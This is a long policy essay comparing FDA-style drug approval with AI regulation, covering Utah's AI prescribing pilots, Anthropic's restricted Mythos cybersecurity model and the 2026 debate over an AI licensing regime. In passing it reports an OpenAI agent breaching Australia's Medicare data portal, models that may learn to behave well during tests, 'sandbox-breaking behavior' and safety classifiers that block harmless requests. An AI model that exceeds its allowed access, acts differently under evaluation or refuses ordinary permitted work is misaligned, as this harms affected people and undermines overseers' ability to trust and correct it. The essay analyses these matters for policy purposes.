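Utah has gone further than FDA by letting AI take part in prescribing. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company, one product and a defined set of tasks, initially for up to 12 months. The office can end an agreement at any time, for any reason. FDA had much less control over AMX0035, which left the market because its maker kept a promise to withdraw it.

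The first prescribing pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions that doctors have already written. It covers about 190 medicines and excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The AI may send renewals directly only after a minimum number of supervised renewals and with the office's approval. The office first set that minimum at 250 in total, but later required 250 within each group of medicines. The change was sensible because success with allergy tablets is poor evidence that the AI can renew blood thinners safely. Even 250 renewals without a serious error are consistent with a true error rate of about 1 in 80.

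In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, warning that patients who keep renewing medicines without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That addressed the concern for the first phase, but the pilot was meant to move beyond that phase.

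In May the office defended the program on grounds of need. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full medical record. The office conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. But by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement might shut out the people with the most to gain. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage but not require patients to share records or speak to a clinician. It also told the company to stop disclaiming liability for malpractice and to drop flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list.

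The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed. The pilot can address only part of this problem. People also skip medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, which faster renewals don't address.

Early results are reassuring about safety but offer little evidence of benefit. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah said that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, and that the system was generally overcautious. About three months into the pilot, the office wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits". It had scheduled most measurements of benefit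 for later phases. The promised benefit is that people who would have gone without their medicine now get it, which agreement with clinicians doesn't measure.

In October 2026 Utah let an AI issue new prescriptions, starting with acne. The company, Nolla Health, charges from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from approved creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and it turns away children, pregnant women and people with severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

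1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next stage, covering 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily.
3. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a somewhat different scheme for such pilots. Two physicians must approve each early prescription. A company can apply to advance only if the physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI never misses a case it should have refused. Later reviews are weekly, then monthly. If a severe injury occurs, the system returns to full human review.

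Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says AI will matter most when it helps people "get care they otherwise would not receive". Acne is an odd test of that claim, but mistakes in treating it are likely to do less harm. The office says it becomes less willing to test a use as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. Utah has therefore tried its least certain prescriber on people with mild acne, whereas the drug system gives its least certain products to some of the sickest patients. An ALS patient who takes a useless drug may have had no better option, but someone with an unstable heart condition who relies on a faulty AI may be giving up a doctor who would have caught the problem.

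The need for care influences which pilots Utah approves. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cited shortages of mental health providers in most of the state's counties when it explained a psychiatric refill program. Despite these shortages, the program excludes controlled substances and unstable patients. For now, the risk of a wrong answer limits what the AI may do in a trial.

Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA's permission before the pilot began. Utah maintains that its agreements don't interfere with FDA's powers.

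### Applications and the models beneath them

The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, argues that the FDA's methods carry over most directly to finished applications, which a regulator can test for safety and effectiveness. It expects difficulties that may be intractable with base models, the general models on which other companies build their products. Utah's acne pilot supports this view, because officials could list the permitted drugs, exclude the patients most at risk and count disagreements with doctors. Nobody could write a comparable list for everything people ask ChatGPT to do. The institute also complains that AI policy has focused on risk and paid too little attention to whether systems work. Approval by use would at least force companies to address that question.

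The best objection is that application makers don't control the model they depend on. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the British Ada Lovelace Institute, considers FDA-style oversight of the base models themselves. A flaw in a base model can affect hundreds of applications at once, and the companies that built those applications may be unable to find or fix it. FDA's discussion paper runs into this difficulty because FDA would hold the device maker responsible for the finished product, even though the model's developer can change the underlying model. As Covington explains, FDA's answer is a confidential file that model developers could submit voluntarily, though FDA concedes that they have "limited incentive to disclose".

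Approving applications also misses people who use the chatbot directly. If Nolla's system turns a woman away because her acne is too severe, she can ask ChatGPT what to do about it. The approval process also misses fraudsters, because they will not apply.

AI Now has the better argument about benefits, since nobody can measure how much good a model does without specifying what it is for. But some harms can arise however the model is used, and a regulator can address those only by examining the model itself. Regulators could review both the model and its applications. A grave need might then justify accepting more doubt about one application, such as a diagnostic tool for patients far from a hospital, but not relaxing the checks on the underlying model, because its developer also supplies that model to everyone else.

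## Claude Mythos and access according to need

Utah's pilots and FDA's discussion paper sort medical AI by use, while Anthropic began sorting access by user in April 2026. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was exceptionally good at breaking into software. The company withheld the model from the public but gave it to organizations that maintain software millions of people depend on. By November it was selling two versions of the same underlying model. Everyone could buy the version with strong safeguards, and approved security teams and biomedical researchers could buy one with fewer safeguards. This looks much like restricted distribution of a drug, except that the manufacturer decides who gets it.

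### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the program Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker crash a system, steal data or take control. It had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

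The same skill can be used to repair software or attack it. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and feared that some would release them carelessly, so it wanted defenders to have a head start. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, cites an Axios report that Anthropic had privately warned top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year.

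The 12 launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could run test attacks and search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days.

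In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose them because it estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a measure of grave need, as is FDA's assessment of how sick a patient is, but here the need belongs mostly to people who never applied and who would suffer if an applicant's defenses failed.

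### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

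Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real vulnerabilities but only 62.4% were high or critical. A single batch can be much worse. VulnCheck, a security company, describes one that included three false positives, an ordinary bug and one confirmed vulnerability.

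Finding a flaw protects users only after someone repairs it and they install the repair, and there were more flaws than people available to repair them. By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, puts the figure for flaws of every severity at 97 out of 1,596. It was still early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code.

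Drug regulators would treat the number of flaws found as a surrogate endpoint for the outcome that matters, which is fewer successful attacks. The number of patches installed would be a better surrogate. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by October. Two days after that report, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" and offered open-source projects free scans and help with patches.

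In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the program a "fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without the details. Anthropic has good reason not to publish unpatched flaws, since that would help attackers, but this reason doesn't apply to sharing them with an outside auditor bound to secrecy. FDA reviewers, for example, routinely examine drug companies' confidential data.

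### One model, two products

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it lacked safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to the public and knew of no other developer that had them. It released such a model to the public on June 9. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered all existing safeguards insufficient.

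Anthropic released the public version as Claude Fable 5 and gave Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the classifiers also flagged harmless requests.

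In support of the release, Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards, without finding one. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic had presumably been testing the safeguards well before June 2, so the reversal was less abrupt than it looks from the dates. Still, Anthropic judged for itself whether the evidence was good enough, while a drug company would have had to convince FDA.

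The public product's classifiers sort requests by danger, regardless of need. They allow a birthday poem because it is harmless, but may block a question that might help cure a disease because the answer could also help someone make a weapon. Need matters only when a user applies for the restricted product.

Anthropic kept this design in November, offering Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which would mean the removed blocks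 were mostly false alarms. Later in November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

### How to qualify

In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing's invitations with an application process. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers of access, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

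| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized test attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Authorized test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Main evidence | Identity check and a description of the work | Proof of real security work, background checks | Authority to test such systems, and a reason why Red Team Access is not enough |
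| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Operating a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for the top tier. Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most such operators, because they need to find and fix flaws more than they need to practice attacks. So a serious need helps an applicant reach the top tier only if meeting it requires the more dangerous ability.

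Access also covers one field at a time. A security team approved for Mythos is still subject to the biology safeguards, and biomedical researchers apply through a separate program. This restriction is the scheme's closest equivalent to a drug's indication, although "cybersecurity" is a much broader category than ALS.

OpenAI runs similar programs. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI's cybersecurity program began in February with automated identity checks and later added tiers. By mid-2026 it had three levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5 model, the same model with safeguards adjusted for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialized work such as test attacks. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company considers identity and trust, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more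 broadly. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

For biology, OpenAI asks applicants to verify their identity and affiliation and to show that the research fits their institution's mission. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with it, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. These criteria concern the researcher's credibility more than how serious the disease being studied is.

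### Comparison with a restricted drug

| | Restricted drug | Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the conditions | FDA | Anthropic |
| Who certifies the need | A doctor | Anthropic, with the US government involved in reviews for the top tier |
| Who monitors use | Doctors, hospitals and the manufacturer | Anthropic |
| Who can end access | The doctor for one patient, FDA for everyone | Anthropic, or the government in some circumstances |
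| Who bears most of the harm | The patient | People whose systems or data an attacker reaches |

A doctor who prescribes a restricted drug has examined the patient and doesn't work for the manufacturer, whereas Anthropic judges applicants largely from documents and earns money from those it approves. Anthropic also has a reason to be strict, since one serious attack through an approved account could destroy confidence in the program. But neither motive leads it to approve applicants in the order that would best protect the public.

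Monitoring is easier for AI than for drugs. Endo could not see who crushed an Opana ER tablet, but Mythos runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so software can check each request. By default, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* requires customers to let the company keep 30 days of data, which helps Anthropic spot attacks spread over many requests. Some customers are exempt and can use Mythos without any retention. Anthropic plans to close much of this gap by running automated checks on records that stay in the customer's own systems.

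Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation. This remedy is much faster than the one FDA had for AMX0035, but it protects the user less. FDA must offer a manufacturer a hearing before withdrawing approval. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant reapply after seven days. The government can also intervene, as it did through export controls in June. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic needed official permission to restore access for selected organizations.

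How well revocation works depends on what has leaked. Anthropic can shut an account if a thief uses a stolen password, but if the thief has copied a list of unpatched flaws, only patches will help. That May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers, as well as others it had reported but nobody had fixed. If someone stole the model's parameters, Anthropic would permanently lose control of the model.

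The people harmed would mostly be strangers. If customers in OpenAI's cybersecurity program break the program's terms, they must cover what OpenAI owes to injured third parties, though some government bodies are exempt. This gives customers a reason to guard their accounts, but it only determines whether OpenAI or the customer pays. A victim would first have to find out that the attacker had used an OpenAI model, and whose account the attacker had used.

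Unlike Opana ER and pig organs, Mythos also benefits outsiders. In the transplant formula, E stood for the expected harm to outsiders from each treated patient. Outsiders gain when Cloudflare or Mozilla repairs a flaw, so E can be negative, which favors access. But the gains and losses may fall on different people. Someone whose hospital runs old, unscanned software bears the risk of misuse and gets little of the protection.

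### Weighing need against trust

A drug's side effects don't depend on whether the patient is trustworthy. The danger of Mythos depends heavily on who has it, so need can't be the only criterion. Let b be the benefit of giving an organization access, including the benefit to everyone who relies on its software. Let q be the chance that this access leads to serious misuse, and H the harm that misuse would do. Access does more good than harm when:

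b > q × H

Suppose H is 10,000. A large bank would gain 6 from access and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing serious misuse, so the expected harm is 1. A rural hospital would gain 10, but its weaker security raises the chance to 1 in 500 and the expected harm to 20. The bank should get access and the hospital should not, even though the hospital needs it more. These numbers are invented, but Red Team Access raises the same problem in practice. It requires background checks, devices that the organization controls and, for a company's in-house team, proof of a security program, which organizations with poor security are the least likely to have. Sponsors of pig-heart trials face a similar problem when they turn away dying patients who seem unlikely to follow medical advice.

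Anthropic's best answer is to give users the model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run Mythos in the background and show the user only a warning or a suggested patch. Hospitals do something similar when they give a hazardous drug by infusion instead of sending the patient home with it. If such a tool gave the rural hospital 60% of the benefit and cut its chance of causing misuse to 1 in 10,000, the hospital's net benefit would be 5 units, the same as the bank's.

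The tools carry some risk of their own. Anthropic's version, Claude Security, scans code that the customer owns and returns detailed findings. An attacker could copy open-source code and make use of a list of its flaws, so the protection depends partly on checking who owns the code.

Even careful vetting becomes less reliable as the program grows. If each of 200 organizations has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 18%. With 10,000 organizations, at least one almost certainly will. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. At that scale, the program's safety will depend on how quickly Anthropic notices bad users, because it can't rely on keeping them all out.

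### Favored access, dependence and delay

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It argues that selective access lets AI companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them from criminals. Giving access first to the makers of widely used software is easy to defend because one repair can protect millions of people, but choosing among companies that sell security is harder. News of Mythos in March had pushed down the shares of several such companies, according to Nolan. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, became launch partners in April, while SentinelOne and Zscaler did not.

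In October, Anthropic moved existing Glasswing partners into Specialized Access, which preserved their advantage as early members. A water company that applied later to do ordinary defensive work would usually get the lowest tier. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid interrupting work in progress, but a rule based on need would have applied the same test to existing partners and later applicants.

Approved users can also become dependent on a supplier. Mozilla has worked with Anthropic all year to harden Firefox, and Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results. A team that organizes its work around such a tool can lose access through no fault of its own, as Mythos users did in June. Price is less of a worry for now, because Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2 and less than a third of what Anthropic originally planned to charge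 for Mythos Preview.

The complaint about delay is the strongest, because the argument for a head start assumes that defenders will use it. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but only about 200 organizations had access to Anthropic's model at the time. Three security organizations concluded in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. More users would have found more flaws, but the backlog of repairs suggests that many would have gone unfixed. Expanding access faster would have most helped organizations that could patch their own code.

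How much harm the delay did also depends on how far ahead Mythos was. Schneier denies that it finds flaws better than other models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks, so it had some lead at attacking. If its lead in finding flaws was small, withholding it did little to hinder defenders or protect the public, since both defenders and attackers could get most of the same help elsewhere. By November the gap between Anthropic's own products had narrowed. In a test on 1,829 known vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%, more than the restricted Mythos 5.1 (78.3%) and less than Mythos 5.2 (89.6%). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. Anthropic therefore has to restrict the ability in any model that has it, and its October tiers also cover Opus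 and Sonnet models.

Delay may do more harm in biology, where the needs include treatments for fatal diseases. Anthropic's scientists reported in June that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold and produced strong candidates for 9 of 14 protein targets, though most such candidates never become medicines. But Fable 5 initially passed most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, and Anthropic planned to give only a small number of researchers access to the unrestricted version. Restricting access this way is a form of false rejection, and nobody can identify the patients it harms.

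When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public agencies might eventually be the best place to run such work. That body could publish its criteria, hear appeals and inspect the confidential records that Schneier wants opened. It would do less to reduce delay, and could increase it if it took longer to decide on Defense Access than the two days Anthropic aims for.

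## The 2026 debate over an FDA for AI

Anthropic could choose who got Claude Mythos because no American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. An "FDA for AI" would let a regulator refuse permission. By late 2026 a senior White House adviser, the heads of two leading AI companies and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had all supported some version of the idea. Most of them want an outside body to approve an AI product before a company can sell it, as the FDA does with drugs. Hardly anyone has asked for a regulator that would also follow the FDA in accepting more risk when the need is more serious.

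### From a hearing to an executive order

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, proposed an FDA-like regime to Congress in 2023. It would evaluate the large-scale deployment of AI, "balancing risks and benefit" (quoted in Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*). Libertarian groups and writers quickly opposed the proposal.

Mythos revived the proposal three years later. On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which developers would release risky models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits rather than holding it to that standard. Hassett's version kept the test before release but left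 out the benefits, which Marcus had included.

The technology industry and parts of the White House pushed back. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model if the developer agreed. President Trump was due to sign it on May 21 in front of technology executives, but the White House pulled it at the last minute. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", had urged Trump to reconsider.

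Trump signed a softer version on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order sets no passing score, and a developer can still release a model that does badly on the test.

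Another clause provides that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress could still create a licensing power, and the clause did not take away any power the government already had. It is therefore narrower than the explicit ban on an FDA for AI that Tech Policy Press takes it to be.

CSIS doubted that the order would change much, since most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. Senator Josh Hawley wanted to go further. A bill he had written with Senator Richard Blumenthal would set up an evaluation program in the Department of Energy and require developers to take part.

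### Two models go offline

The government used one of its existing powers, export controls, within weeks. After Anthropic widened access to Fable and Mythos in June, the White House ordered the company to keep foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic found the order too complex to enforce user by user and shut the models down for everyone, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The White House acted because another private company claimed to have found a way around Fable's safeguards.

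Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks, with no established rules or procedure, before it could restore the models. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in July, after tests and talks with the Commerce Department.

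Cato calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways than an open one. It dislikes FDA-style approval for AI, which it expects to be slow and political. But an agency created by Congress would have to publish its reasons, stay within its legal powers and let companies appeal. In June nobody outside the talks knew what had made Fable too dangerous to sell, or what would make it safe enough. Businesses around the world that relied on the models lost access to them without warning.

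Cato also argues that companies will face retaliation if they refuse the supposedly voluntary tests. The episode is poor evidence for that because, by Cato's account, Anthropic had worked with officials to test the model, and Anthropic said the officials had assured it that the model was safe. The episode does strengthen the complaint about arbitrary power, since cooperating did not protect Anthropic.

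Speed is the best defense of what the White House did. If the safeguards on a model that can break into software have failed, waiting for a hearing may be reckless, and publishing the details would help attackers. FDA also acted fast when it halted pig-organ trials in 1997, but the finding behind that decision was public, and researchers knew what they had to do before they could resume. An emergency power could work the same way if the government had to give its evidence to a court or a panel with security clearances within days. Formal procedure doesn't entirely keep politics out, since patients and members of Congress pressed FDA hard over AMX0035.

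### Voluntary promises by December

In early July, the departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). Later that month, the government was close to finishing its voluntary review framework, but it was still unclear which models the framework would cover and whether it was truly voluntary (Hess, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, 2026).

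Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the June crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call". On July 14 he proposed a testing body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry funds and the government supervises. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Marcus welcomed the plan, especially its role for independent experts, in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that industry and the administration might soon agree on something similar.

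When the White House announced an accord with AI companies in September, the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that a week later Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, called for FDA-style approval on a podcast. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 adds in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) that he had come across the idea at a closed briefing for American senators. He pointed out that a drug company has to persuade the FDA before it can sell a new medicine, and that this work costs about a billion dollars. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he wanted at least that much for AI and guessed that only a year or two remained before things got much worse.

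*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the six companies in the accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) accepted in early December for their promises. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. State laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

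### What a gate needs in order to work

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of FDA, and his coauthor Carson Ezell call FDA's method approval regulation, which they define as a regime in which a regulator makes a company test its product before taking some further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Many governments require tests, and many restrict who can enter a market, but approval regulation makes entry depend on the test results.

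The power to test and the power to veto strengthen each other when they are tied together. A company that needs a good result to reach the market will run more tests, and will run them the way the regulator wants. A company with more drugs in development also has a reason to stay honest, because it will need the same regulator's approval again. In 2026 the American government had both powers but kept them separate. The June order gave it tests but no veto, and it could use export controls as a veto without a published test.

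Carpenter and Ezell described the conditions that made approval regulation workable for drugs and found that frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) meets each of them poorly.

Drug approval depends on a definable product. Unlike a drug molecule, a model changes when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, and either step can make it more dangerous. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs its own approval. It would also struggle to pool evidence. Regulators can combine reports of liver damage from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but incidents involving 10 modified versions of a model may reveal little about an eleventh.

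Unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, an AI model can also be dangerous before anyone sells it, because thieves could copy it and developers use unreleased models themselves. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or data centers. FDA similarly requires permission before a company tests a new drug on people.

The risks of frontier AI are harder to measure than those of drugs. Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong. They have decades of data on how drugs injure the liver and heart, and trials large enough to estimate how often. With frontier AI, experts may be able to name a danger but not estimate its probability, and some dangers may not have occurred to anyone. The main method of looking for them is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators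 ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also learn in training to behave well during tests.

The most serious problem for Hinton's comparison is that an AI developer could spend a billion dollars, as a drug company does, and still not have an experiment that measures the chance of a catastrophe. The drug company spends that money largely on trials that answer a known question.

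The FDA knows which drug trials are under way because companies must register a drug before they test it on people. Even so, one study found that five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had met only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. American agencies supervise banks much more closely and employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. AI developers faced no comparable oversight in 2024, and many were reluctant to share information about their models.

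In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australians who depend on Medicare had not chosen to take any risk with OpenAI's agent, so this was a third-party risk that had materialized, unlike the feared epidemic from a pig organ. The breach was small, and it is weak evidence about the chance of a disaster. But regulators learn how dangerous a product is largely from small incidents, and Australian officials could not learn from this one during the three months they were unaware of it.

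Approval rules would be harder to enforce for AI than for medicines, which are difficult to sell in secret because doctors, pharmacists and insurers all have to handle them. A small laboratory could modify an openly published model without telling anyone, and a developer could move to a country with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell are hopeful because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data center operators may notice, and because the cost keeps the number of developers small. The export controls have since shown that the government can stop a large American company overnight when it runs the model on its own computers, but they would do little about a model that people have already downloaded.

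Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an FDA for AI. The FDA took most of a century to develop. The 1906 drug law let the government remove products from sale but not block them in advance, and companies didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. European regulators began with weaker rules and moved toward the American ones, although a race to the bottom was possible. Carpenter and Ezell also point out a problem with waiting for AI rules to mature the same way, because drug law advanced through disasters and the worst AI disaster might leave nobody able to learn from it.

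### The gate and the sliding scale

An approval requirement determines who decides and what evidence they see, but not how much risk they should accept. A government can therefore copy the FDA's requirement without copying its risk tolerance.

The fullest American proposal is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which stands to be regulated under the plan. The essay compares AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs" but takes aviation as its model, proposing an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Outside experts would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in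 one of these areas, or reverse its release, but could not use the power for anything else.

Aviation standards don't vary with the passenger's need. A woman flying to see her dying father and a man flying to a beach share the same aircraft, so the FAA couldn't accept a weaker wing for her sake without also endangering him and everyone under the flight path. A general-purpose model is similar, since a cancer researcher and a man who wants a birthday poem share one set of safeguards.

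| | Who can stop a release | What changes the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs under FDA | FDA | Looser when the disease is graver and the alternatives worse |
| June 2026 order | Nobody, under the order itself | No standard to pass |
| Amodei's plan | The government, after outside tests | The same high standard for every model above the computing threshold |
| Hassabis's plan | An industry-funded body under government supervision, once its tests have proved reliable | The same tests for every frontier model, whatever its country of origin |

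*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, has a sliding scale based only on danger. It would sort models into hazard levels, as the government already does with nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle germs, and require stronger safeguards at each higher level. It opens by acknowledging that the models that could help cure deadly diseases could also help someone make a biological weapon, but the chance of a cure would not affect a model's hazard level.

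A fixed standard still takes some account of benefits. People accept that some airplanes will crash because flying is useful, and if it were useless, no crash would be tolerable. The regulator weighs the benefit once, when it sets the standard for all aircraft, and a manufacturer can't reopen the question by promising that its next plane will carry transplant organs. Settling the question in advance is an advantage for AI, where promised benefits are large and hard to check.

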